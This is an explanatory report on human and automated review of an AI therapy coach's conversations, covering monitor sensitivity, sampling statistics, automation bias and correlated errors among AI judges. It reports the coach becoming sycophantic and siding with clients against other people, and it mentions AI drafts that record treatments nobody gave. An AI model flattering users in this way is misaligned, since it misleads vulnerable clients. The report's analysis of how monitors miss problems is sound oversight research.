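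*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

Reviewers catch many errors in other kinds of text. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed them, and the sixth, the least experienced, left them in. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But reviewers can miss even plain factual errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians in the drafted-replies study missed the typo in the drug name.

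### Could reading everything make care less safe?

Scult and colleagues argue that a clinician who reviews hundreds of AI conversations may miss serious failures. They reason that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes, and that as an AI improves, its reviewer is left passively watching for infrequent errors. They recommend concentrating human attention on the conversations most likely to need it, which they expect to reduce fatigue and automation bias.

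Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The company already reviews by exception, and reading everything would probably cost it a lot more. The argument may still be right, but these ties are a reason to want a direct comparison of the two methods, which the paper doesn't provide.

The paper's only citation on vigilance is Mackworth's work, but a 30-minute limit on sustained attention hardly matters to a therapist who reads one conversation every 11 days. The experiments on rare targets, which the paper doesn't cite, would support its argument better.

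Even a reviewer who notices only a third of the problems in unflagged conversations finds some that nobody would otherwise have seen, so overlooking many problems doesn't necessarily make clients less safe. Reading every conversation does harm only if it makes something else worse. Reviewers might become less attentive to flagged conversations or answer alerts later. They might also spoil good drafts, as g-AMIE's reviewers sometimes did.

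Suppose the monitor flags a share $s$ of concerning conversations. If the reviewer reads everything, she also recognizes a share $u$ of the concerning ones that the monitor missed, which adds $(1-s)u$ to the total. But if the extra reading tires her, so that the share of flagged ones she recognizes falls by $d$, she loses $s \times d$. Reading everything then lowers the total if

$$d > \frac{(1-s)\,u}{s}$$

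With $s$ at 0.95 and $u$ at 0.5, a drop of only 2.6 percentage points in the reviewer's recognition would cancel the benefit. Scult and colleagues could therefore be right about dangers that a monitor detects well. But Szoke's language model found only 74 percent of the conversations in which an AI responded badly to a hint of self-harm. At that sensitivity, the reviewer's recognition would have to fall by almost 18 points to cancel the benefit. The reviewer could also avoid some of the loss by handling alerts first and reading the rest later.

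Grow Therapy's results suggest that reading only flagged conversations misses many problems. Its clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations that the automated evaluator had flagged as in the others. The paper doesn't report what share of conversations was flagged, but if it were 10 percent, the flagged conversations would include only about 31 percent of the low-quality ones. Review by exception also may not reduce automation bias, because a therapist who opens only flagged conversations relies completely on the monitor for the rest, which risks the omission errors seen in the flight simulator.

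A direct test would randomly assign some reviewers to read every conversation and others to read only flagged ones plus a small random sample. Both groups would have the same paid hours. An independent panel would decide which conversations were concerning, and the investigators would count how many of those led to timely action.

By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 60 percent rate from a 70 percent rate takes about 360 concerning conversations in each group. If 1 percent of conversations are concerning, a study would need about 72,000 across both groups, roughly two months of Grow Therapy's traffic. The real number would be higher because conversations read by the same reviewer aren't independent. To separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes, a study could also give some reviewers deliberately wrong labels and others correct labels for the same conversations. *Automation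 Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* makes this kind of comparison between erroneous and error-free recommendations.

### What helps reviewers

Short sessions are easy to arrange, and good evidence shows that breaks help in tasks that involve watching. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance. A shared team could reasonably read in blocks of 20 to 30 minutes, though the best length for transcripts is a guess, and breaks don't make problems less rare.

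Asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's view has more mixed support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced overreliance, but the dermatology physicians committed to an answer first and still gave up the right one in 35 percent of the cases that tested them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated the percentage of tumor cells in an image on their own. AI advice then moved their estimates across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, 38 times from right to wrong and 29 times from wrong to right. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomized trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

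When a therapist has to approve an AI's answer, forming her own judgment first takes little effort. For example, before she opens a draft about exposure exercises, she can write one line on what she would tell the client. This suits urgent alerts less well, because a reviewer woken at night needs to know immediately what triggered the alert.

Planted test cases address the rarity of errors more directly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require airports to use. The system adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveler's bag and tells the screener at once if she finds it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

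Becker's team tested planted targets on 102 students searching for a T among Ls. A real target appeared in 10 percent of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with planted targets and feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. But when they had to look for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared among the planted targets. Practice with planted suicidal remarks might therefore not help a reviewer spot sycophancy.

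Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit from planted targets. They compared one reader who saw many planted targets with two readers who saw none, keeping the workload equal. In their more realistic experiment, planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, so the readers had mainly become more willing to report something. More false alarms may still be acceptable to a practice that would take 20 false alerts to avoid one missed crisis.

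Planted cases also measure how much a reviewer misses. Evans and colleagues kept planted cases in a hospital's workflow for nine months, and no radiologist reported recognizing one. A therapy practice could plant conversations under invented names in a shared team's queue. A therapist would notice an invented client in her own list, and using a real client's name could lead someone to phone him about a suicidal remark he never made. The system should reveal that a case is planted as soon as the reviewer tries to act on it. Even 50 planted cases give only a rough measure. If a reviewer misses 15 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 44 percent.

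Adding a second reviewer doubles the cost of review. Two reviewers who each caught 70 percent of problems would together catch 91 percent if their mistakes were independent. But Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. A team reviewer and the client's own therapist know different things, so their mistakes may overlap less. The expense seems easiest to justify for answers that could cause permanent harm, such as those about whether a drug is safe for a particular client.

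Making reviewers give reasons for approving a message has weaker support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but imposing accountability may not help. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots airline-style flight scenarios and found that making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more careful people.

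The pilots also tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there. A reviewer could sincerely give a reason based on something the client never wrote. Requiring her to select the relevant sentence in the transcript would prevent this, although she could still misread that sentence.

### From a concerning conversation to timely action

A missed error by the reviewer matters more or less depending on what happens before and after it. As an illustration, suppose the monitor flags 95 percent of concerning conversations, the reviewer recognizes 70 percent of those, and someone takes timely action in 90 percent of the cases she recognizes. Together they handle

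$$0.95 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \approx 0.60$$

or about 60 percent of concerning conversations. If 1 percent of the therapist's 90 weekly conversations are concerning, she has about 47 such conversations a year, and about 19 of them get no timely response. The monitor misses only two or three of those.

| Change | Monitor flags | Reviewer recognizes | Timely action | Handled in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
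| None | 95% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Halve the monitor's misses | 97.5% | 70% | 90% | 61% |
| Halve the reviewer's misses | 95% | 85% | 90% | 73% |
| Halve late or absent action | 95% | 70% | 95% | 63% |

With these inputs, the practice should focus on improving the reviewer's performance, because even a perfect monitor would raise the total only to 63 percent. A vendor's promise of 99 percent sensitivity therefore matters little here.

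A practice that uses its own numbers in the chain has to measure each one on the conversations that reach that step. For example, the reviewer's 70 percent should be measured on concerning conversations that the monitor flagged. These are probably easier to recognize than the ones it missed, and the reviewer already knows from the alert that something may be wrong.

The step that misses the most cases also differs from one problem to another. If the monitor flagged only 30 percent of clients who were slowly withdrawing, the same reviewer and response would handle 19 percent of those cases. Halving the reviewer's misses would raise that to 23 percent, while halving the monitor's would raise it to 41 percent. A more attentive reviewer would help the client who stopped going to choir practice only if that client's conversations reached the reviewer.

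## Checking the conversations that raised no alert

If the monitor misses a client who has stopped going to choir, the alert queue won't show it. Reviewers open every alert, so a practice can count how many were correct, but it can't calculate the monitor's sensitivity from those records because sensitivity also depends on the conversations nobody opened.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 conversations and reviewers confirm 55. If the other 9,900 contain nothing concerning, the monitor's sensitivity is 100 percent. If 495 of them are concerning, it is 10 percent. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations could not tell the difference.

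Reviewing only the conversations that raised an alert leads to what statisticians call verification bias. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that human labels on some of an AI's outputs can't by themselves establish how many of the unchecked outputs are wrong. Random selection solves this because it gives every conversation a known chance of being reviewed. A reviewer who picks conversations that look suspicious will find more problems, but mostly of kinds she already knows about.

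Client complaints are a poor substitute for reading the conversations, because a client who enjoys hearing that her friend is to blame has no reason to complain. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between user reports and the amount of rule-breaking content that users saw on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform.

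Reading even a small sample of messages that raised no alert can reveal cases the detectors missed. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used automated detectors to find users mistreating chatbots. Its author then read 29 messages that the detectors had passed and found mistreatment in four, or 13.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.5 to 30.6 percent, but it understates the uncertainty because the 29 weren't a simple random sample.

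### How Grow Therapy selects conversations

Grow Therapy combines alerts, automated scoring and random reading. Scult and colleagues described the system in September 2026, after more than 350,000 conversations.

Each message from a client goes to two language models at the same time. One writes the coach's reply, while the other checks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence by a partner and medical emergencies. If the concern is mild, the coach checks on the client's safety and offers resources. It might ask a client who describes fights with her husband whether she feels safe at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the therapist through the therapist's online portal. The therapist decides whether the client can use the coach again. The paper gives no time limit for responding to the notification.

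Another model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Clinical psychologists and social workers then read a subset, giving priority to safety events and sampling low-scoring or unusually long conversations at higher rates. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline.

*Responsible AI in mental health*, the company's May 2026 white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, also mentions reading both randomly selected and flagged conversations. It reports that nearly 80,000 clients used the coach in its first five months, but gives the share reviewed by the clinical team only as "a portion of all interactions". Neither document gives the number of conversations that clinicians read.

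### What the fourfold figure leaves open

Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations, so the scoring model is clearly much better than chance at choosing what to read. Scult and colleagues, most of whom are company employees, conclude that it captures "a substantial proportion of quality concerns". That doesn't follow from the ratio alone, as the invented numbers below show, and the paper gives no miss rate.

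| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that are poor | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Poor conversations | 200 | 450 | 650 |

The flagged conversations are four times as likely to be poor, but 450 of the 650 poor ones (69 percent) were never flagged. In general, if the model flags a share $f$ of conversations and these are $k$ times as likely to be poor, the flagged ones include this share of all poor conversations:

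$$\frac{kf}{kf + 1 - f}$$

With $k$ at 4, the model catches 17 percent of poor conversations if it flags one conversation in 20, and 50 percent if it flags one in five. At a given $k$, the rates of poor conversations don't affect this share, but they matter a lot to clients. If 2 percent of flagged conversations and 0.5 percent of unflagged ones were poor, the model would still miss 69 percent of poor conversations, but that would be 45 conversations instead of 450.

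The ratio of four could be too high. The paper doesn't say whether clinicians knew a conversation's score when they rated it, and clinicians who know that a conversation scored badly may look harder for faults. In the Ash audit, by contrast, Stamatis and colleagues hid the automated results from the clinicians who read the 600 random conversations.

The same doubt applies to Grow Therapy's finding that clinicians were less likely to call a low-scoring conversation problematic if the safety system had intervened in it. Scult and colleagues think the intervention had often already corrected the problem, but knowing about the intervention may also have made the clinicians more lenient.

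Grow Therapy should be able to estimate its miss rate from data it already has. It would multiply the share of poor conversations in its random sample by the number of unflagged conversations.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose a share $p$ of unflagged conversations are misses. The chance that $n$ of them, drawn at random, include no misses is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5 percent:

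$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a reviewer finds no misses in 300 random conversations, the rule of three lets the practice say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 conversations with no misses. The reading times below assume 1,500 words per conversation, as before.

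| Unflagged conversations read | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 31 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 63 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 313 hours |

A bound of 1 percent may mean very little for a rare problem. If only 1 percent of conversations are concerning, a monitor that had been switched off would still pass a 300-conversation audit about one time in 20. To show that the monitor misses no more than a tenth of the concerning conversations, the practice needs a bound of about 0.1 percent, which requires reviewing about 3,000 conversations and finding no concerning ones.

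The Ash audit found no missing crisis resources in 600 random conversations, which puts the failure rate below 0.5 percent of all conversations. But only about 1 percent of those conversations involved any risk that called for such resources, so the failure rate among conversations with that risk could still be as high as about half.

Stamatis and colleagues also make a much tighter estimate. Their language-model judge led them to three failures among 20,000 conversations. If the judge caught only 54 percent of cases, the lower limit of its confidence interval, the true number would be about 5.5, or 0.03 percent. This assumes that the judge detects failures as reliably as it detects other risky conversations. If the same odd wording caused both Ash and the judge to make errors, the failures would be concentrated among the conversations the judge missed.

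These bounds are weaker when readers miss problems or when several conversations come from the same client. A reader who notices only 70 percent of problems would have to read about 430 conversations without finding one to reach a 1 percent bound. Conversations with the same client also tend to go wrong in the same way. If an audit reads ten conversations from each of 30 clients, and the correlation between one client's conversations is 0.1, the 300 conversations carry as much information as about 158 independent ones. The bound then rises from 1 to 1.9 percent, so an audit should cover as many clients as possible.

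### Weighting the sample

Grow Therapy's clinicians deliberately read more of the conversations that are likely to be poor. Such a sample will contain a higher share of poor conversations than the full set does, but the practice can correct for this if it knows how many conversations each group contains. The next example splits the same 10,000 invented conversations into three groups.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Poor among those read | Conversations each one represents | Estimated poor |
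|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a low score | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Long, not flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| All others | 8,000 | 100 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 37 | | 650 |

Without weights, 37 of 300 conversations are poor, or 12.3 percent. With each conversation weighted by the number it represents, the estimate is 650 of 10,000, or 6.5 percent. The formula is

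$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat\theta_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of conversations in group $j$, $N$ is the total, and $\hat\theta_j$ is the share of poor conversations among those read from that group. It works only if the reviewers choose at random within each group.

The 95 percent margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points either way. Most of it comes from the last group, where one more poor conversation would add 80 to the estimated number. If reviewers read the groups in proportion to their size (30, 30 and 240 conversations), the margin falls to 2.7 points. Under the best split, known as Neyman allocation, reviewers would also read more from groups with more varied results. Here they would read about 52, 44 and 204 conversations, with a margin of 2.6 points.

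Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then repeatedly drew small samples to estimate its accuracy. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.46 with proportional sampling and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation requires knowing the error rates beforehand, so proportional sampling is the practical choice for estimating an overall rate.

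Proportional sampling finds few examples of a rare problem, though. Pinterest gives items with more views and higher automated risk scores a greater chance of selection, then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking items for the same number of labels. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero, so even content with a very low risk score can be sampled.

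Relying too heavily on the score to select items makes the estimates less precise. In a simulation with the same number of labels, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged. Low-scoring items were then so unlikely to be selected that each one selected stood for a huge number of others. The interval widened less, by 63 percent, when the team made the score much worse at separating good content from bad, and the estimates stayed accurate on average.

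### Dividing the reading hours

Alerts that require action have to come first. Suppose a shared team has 20 hours a week for reading and serves 30 therapists like the one in the earlier examples, with a total of 2,700 conversations and 60 alerts a week. At ten minutes each, the alerts take ten hours. The other ten hours are enough for 96 random conversations, so the team could read 300 in just over three weeks and 3,000 in about seven months.

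A therapist working alone with one hour a week would spend 20 minutes on her two alerts and have time for about six random conversations. She would need almost a year to read 300 and about nine years to read 3,000. She can still learn from reading a few, but measuring how often the monitor misses a problem is a job for a group of practices or the vendor.

Random reading is useful because it lets the team fix the causes of missed conversations. It will look wasteful if the team counts only the problems it finds. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the team would find one missed conversation per 104 hours of reading, while about half of its alerts would be correct. But the same rate amounts to about 140 missed conversations a year across the 30 therapists, and a fix that caught half of them would catch about 70 more conversations a year.

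Reviewers can spend the hours left for quality on finding poor conversations or on measuring how common they are. In the invented example, 300 flagged conversations would contain about 60 poor ones, compared with 24 in a Neyman sample of the same size. Flagged conversations are therefore better for collecting examples of what goes wrong, but reviewers can't use them to estimate how often it goes wrong in conversations that weren't flagged.

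A reasonable compromise is to reserve a fixed number of hours for reading random conversations and use whatever time remains for low-priority flags. The random reading shouldn't depend on having a quiet week, because the monitor may well miss more when clients are having a bad time, and those are the weeks when the team would otherwise skip it.

### Using AI to direct human attention

Researchers in scalable oversight have tested arrangements much like Grow Therapy's, in which one AI judges another's work and people check only some of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI with a search engine check 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority verdict of human raters.

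The team measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times and counting how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

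This is a real gain for reading 15 percent of the material. But the AI made about 236 errors, and only 111 were in the sentences that people checked. The AI was more confident about the other 125, so no one checked them. An evaluator that sends a therapist only the conversations it is unsure about would also leave its more confident errors unchecked.

The type of help also mattered. When raters saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they did worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Once raters had more practice, even the search results no longer helped, and showing the verdict with reasoning and confidence lowered their accuracy. A quality reviewer should probably see the passages that lowered a conversation's score before she sees the score.

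A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 tasks, such as spotting unsafe plans or deception by an AI. People and Claude Sonnet did about equally well overall (62.5 and 65.3 percent), but they did well on different tasks. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have reached 78 percent.

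None of the team's methods consistently came close to that. Across 260 combinations of tasks and settings, choosing between the person and the AI by confidence was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two alone, even when the team picked the best rule afterwards. People were also less useful as a check when they had help from Sonnet. Groups of three corrected 36.7 percent of Sonnet's errors without help, but only 20.6 percent when they could see its three most likely answers. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the drop.

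AI critics can find many of the faults in a text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted something. An AI critic might therefore notice a coach's bad advice but overlook that the coach never asked a worried client about her safety. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the study doesn't show how much human time the critics would waste.

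### Mistakes that judges share

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. If $n$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

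Ten judges built from smaller open models had a $\rho$ of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a $\rho$ of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent, even though they come from different companies.

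Other studies agree that better models don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Errors overlapped more among the more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

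Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, and found that the language models also made nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct. Grow Therapy's evaluator is a separate model from the coach, but the two may still make the same mistakes. If both treat agreement with an upset client as empathy, a sycophantic conversation will get a good score and few people will read it.

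Human readers make mistakes too, but their mistakes overlap less with an AI's than a second AI's would. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for two models, Sonnet and Gemini. If a practice already has one AI evaluator, having a clinician read randomly chosen conversations for an hour is probably a better check than adding a second AI evaluator.

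### Checking the judge against people

A practice can use an AI judge to estimate how common a problem is, but the share of conversations it flags isn't the answer. If the judge flags a share $q$ of conversations, catches a share $s$ of the concerning ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the true rate is

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In December 2025, 224 of 10,000 conversations (2.24 percent) were flagged in at least three of the Ash judge's four runs. With the sensitivity of 100 percent and false positive rate of 0.84 percent from the random sample, the formula gives a true rate of about 1.4 percent. But the confidence interval for the judge's specificity allows a false positive rate from 0.3 to 1.9 percent, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.9 percent, even if the sensitivity is exactly right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*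 (2025) sets out the correction and criticizes the common practice of reporting a judge's results without such an interval.

Measuring $s$ and $f$ takes human ratings, often more than using a model as a judge saves. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers, and only six needed fewer human ratings than checking a random sample directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have needed four times as many human ratings as direct checking. When most answers are correct, a judge can be highly accurate by approving nearly everything. The study used multiple-choice questions, but the same problem is likely with therapy conversations because most of them are harmless.

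A practice may therefore do better to measure how common a problem is by reading a random sample, and to use the judge mainly to find examples.

Even a well-tested judge needs checking again later. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge's verdicts can start to differ from people's because the conversations have changed. In its experiments, repeatedly revising the judge's instructions could restore its performance. A practice's conversations might change when it starts treating teenagers, whose jokes and slang didn't appear in earlier ones.

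A vendor may also replace the judge's underlying model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of examples whose human ratings never change. If the judge's scores on those examples shift, the judge has changed. If scores fall only on new conversations, the coach or the clients have probably changed. The fixed set can't show whether the judge scores new kinds of conversation accurately, so a practice still needs new human ratings.

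Netflix does this on a large scale for the short texts that explain why it recommends a show. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that people rated about 300 new texts a week during the company's tests. If the LLM judge's agreement with those ratings fell too far, the system started revising the judge's instructions, subject to human review. In the company's original test set of about 900 texts, 54 percent were failures, far more than in normal use. This high share helps measure whether a judge recognizes failures, but Kong and colleagues warn that agreement on this set doesn't show how many failures reach users.

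Human ratings are an imperfect standard. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were. Their ratings correlated at only 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the AI judge's. Clinicians agreed much more in the Ash audit, where they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time about whether a conversation involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. A practice should have two people independently rate a share of the sample, especially for vague qualities such as empathy.

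The judge may also give different verdicts on the same conversation. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) ran a judge three times on short mental health conversations, and the verdict changed on 10.2 percent of them. If a single run determines which conversations a clinician reads, some will be left out by chance.

### Changing thresholds and prompts

Grow Therapy's clinicians found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, which interrupted their conversations. Scult and colleagues say that after the company adjusted the thresholds, an evaluation showed fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting genuine concerns, but they give no figures for either.

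The second claim is hard to verify because a racing heart and a tight chest can also be signs of a heart attack. One way to check it is to run the old and new thresholds side by side and read the conversations that only the old ones would have flagged. Any misses caused by the change must be in that group, which may be small enough to read in full.

Stamatis and colleagues had a similar group of 318 September conversations, which only one or two runs of their judge had flagged. None lacked needed crisis resources, so the rule of three puts the group's failure rate below 0.94 percent.

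Grow Therapy's reviewers also noticed that the coach tended to side with clients against other people. The company traced this partly to the coach's memory of the conversation. As the client's complaints accumulated, the coach increasingly adopted the client's view instead of gently questioning it. After the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could see, the coach's scores for avoiding sycophancy improved, though the company didn't report by how much.

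Giving the coach less history may make it forget that the client said last week that her friend had apologized, or what "red" means in her private code. The safety monitor doesn't need the same limit, so a practice could shorten only the coach's memory.

Neither example proves that reviewers needed to read conversations at random. The needless crisis messages were false alerts, so reviewers could have found them by reading the alerts. The paper doesn't say whether the sycophantic conversations came from the random sample or from the conversations with low scores.

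Grow Therapy tests each new version of the coach's instructions on simulated conversations, then compares it with the current version among real clients. A practice should also restart its audit count after any substantial change to the coach or monitor, because the 1 percent bound from reading 300 clean conversations applies only to the version audited.

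## Acting on a review, client consent and legal duty

Suppose a reviewer reading randomly selected conversations on Monday morning finds that the AI told a client on Friday evening that ibuprofen was safe with her blood thinner. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The monitor missed the message, so nobody received an alert.

The reviewer should phone the client first and ask whether she has taken the drug and noticed any bleeding. A reviewer who is a therapist usually isn't qualified to judge the answers, so she needs a pharmacist or doctor she can bring into the call. The reviewer should then pause the AI for this client, because it may repeat the advice if the client asks again. She should post a written correction in the same chat, directly under the wrong answer, so the client will find it if she scrolls back. The reviewer should also record what the AI wrote, what she told the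 client and when, and who made each decision.

The case should stay open until the client has confirmed the correction. A read receipt shows only that the app displayed the message. It is better to ask the client what she will take for her headaches from now on, because her answer will show whether she has understood. At Alan, a doctor had to send a closing message after every exchange with Mo, so corrections could go in that message.

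### Why late corrections fail

If the client took ibuprofen three times a day from Friday evening, she has had about seven doses by Monday morning, and the correction can prevent only later doses. The delay does a different kind of harm to the client whom the coach advised to avoid a friend. By Thursday's session she may have ended the friendship and told other people why, so accepting the correction would mean admitting that she made a mistake.

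People also keep using information after learning it was wrong. In *Sources of the continued influence effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that paint and gas cylinders in a closet had caused it, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint and gas when explaining the fire, but fewer did if the correction gave them another cause. A correction should therefore replace the wrong advice with something the client can use, such as the name of a painkiller her doctor considers safe.

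The AI may need correcting too, because if it can draw on earlier conversations with this client, it could repeat its wrong answer in May. The reviewer should also have someone search for the same advice in other clients' conversations.

### Pausing the AI and restoring access

At Grow Therapy, the treating therapist decides when a paused client may use the coach again. Scult and colleagues add that therapists can switch the coach off for one client or all of their clients.

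After a real crisis, the therapist should decide how much of the AI to restore, because she knows the client and can talk with him first. She might restore the exercises she has set and leave open-ended conversation off for another week. But nearly half the alerts from a monitor as accurate as the one in the Ash audit are false. If every alert paused the AI, a client who quoted a bleak song lyric on Friday night could lose access until his therapist came back on Monday. The reviewer on duty should be able to lift a pause that was plainly a mistake, as long as she records why.

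Other pauses need a deadline, perhaps the end of the next working day, after which a covering colleague decides. The client should know the deadline and the reason for the pause. Otherwise he may see the pause as punishment for mentioning suicide and not mention it next time.

If the AI caused the problem, the therapist can judge whether her client is well enough to use it, but only the people who run the system can find out whether the fault is still there.

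A client whose access has been paused can still open a general chatbot. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that in their experience clients see the advantage of a supervised tool that knows their context. They give no figures, and a client who has just lost access during a bad night may not care much about supervision.

### What clients need to know

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) has the most specific advice on telling clients about review. The guidance has no legal force of its own. Under it, a therapist who recommends a chatbot as part of treatment should explain how and how often she will monitor the conversations, and get the client's informed consent before the client starts using it. If she later wants to change how much she reads, she should discuss the change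 with the client and get consent again. She should also explain what the AI can't do in an emergency and where to get help instead.

For a practice without night cover, the notice to clients could read:

> Your therapist reads a summary of these chats before each session and can open the full text. Software checks every chat for signs of danger, but it misses some. When it finds one, a reviewer at our practice reads that part of the chat, usually within an hour. Our quality team also reads a few chats chosen at random. Nobody reads chats from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., and during those hours the AI will only help with exercises your therapist has set. If you might hurt yourself or someone else, call or text 988 now.

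A vendor will want to cut the sentence about the software's mistakes. Without it, a client who hears nothing from the practice could reasonably conclude that someone has read her messages and isn't worried.

A client who read the notice in January is also unlikely to remember the reading hours at two in the morning in March. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before first use, again after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. A practice could repeat its notice about readers on the same schedule, and show the sentence about the night every time a client opens the chat after 10 p.m.

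There is little research on false reassurance, but Cerebral's experience suggests that it is a real danger. Its patients sent crisis messages through a chat they often used for appointments and prescriptions. They may not have believed that anyone was watching the chat, but an AI that answers within seconds gives a much stronger impression that someone is there.

### Whether clients hold back

A client who knows her therapist will read her conversation with an AI may leave things out. Nobody seems to have tested this well, so the evidence comes from related situations.

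The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) notes that users may feel more privacy and less stigma when confiding in an AI than in a person. It cites a survey in which 33 percent of teenagers said they would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. In *It's only a computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk about themselves with a virtual interviewer. Those who believed software ran the interviewer reported less fear of disclosing and showed more sadness than those who believed a person controlled it.

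A reviewed AI falls between those two conditions, since software replies but a person will eventually read what the client said. The effect could be smaller than in the experiment because the reader isn't present, or larger because the client will have to face the reader at their next session.

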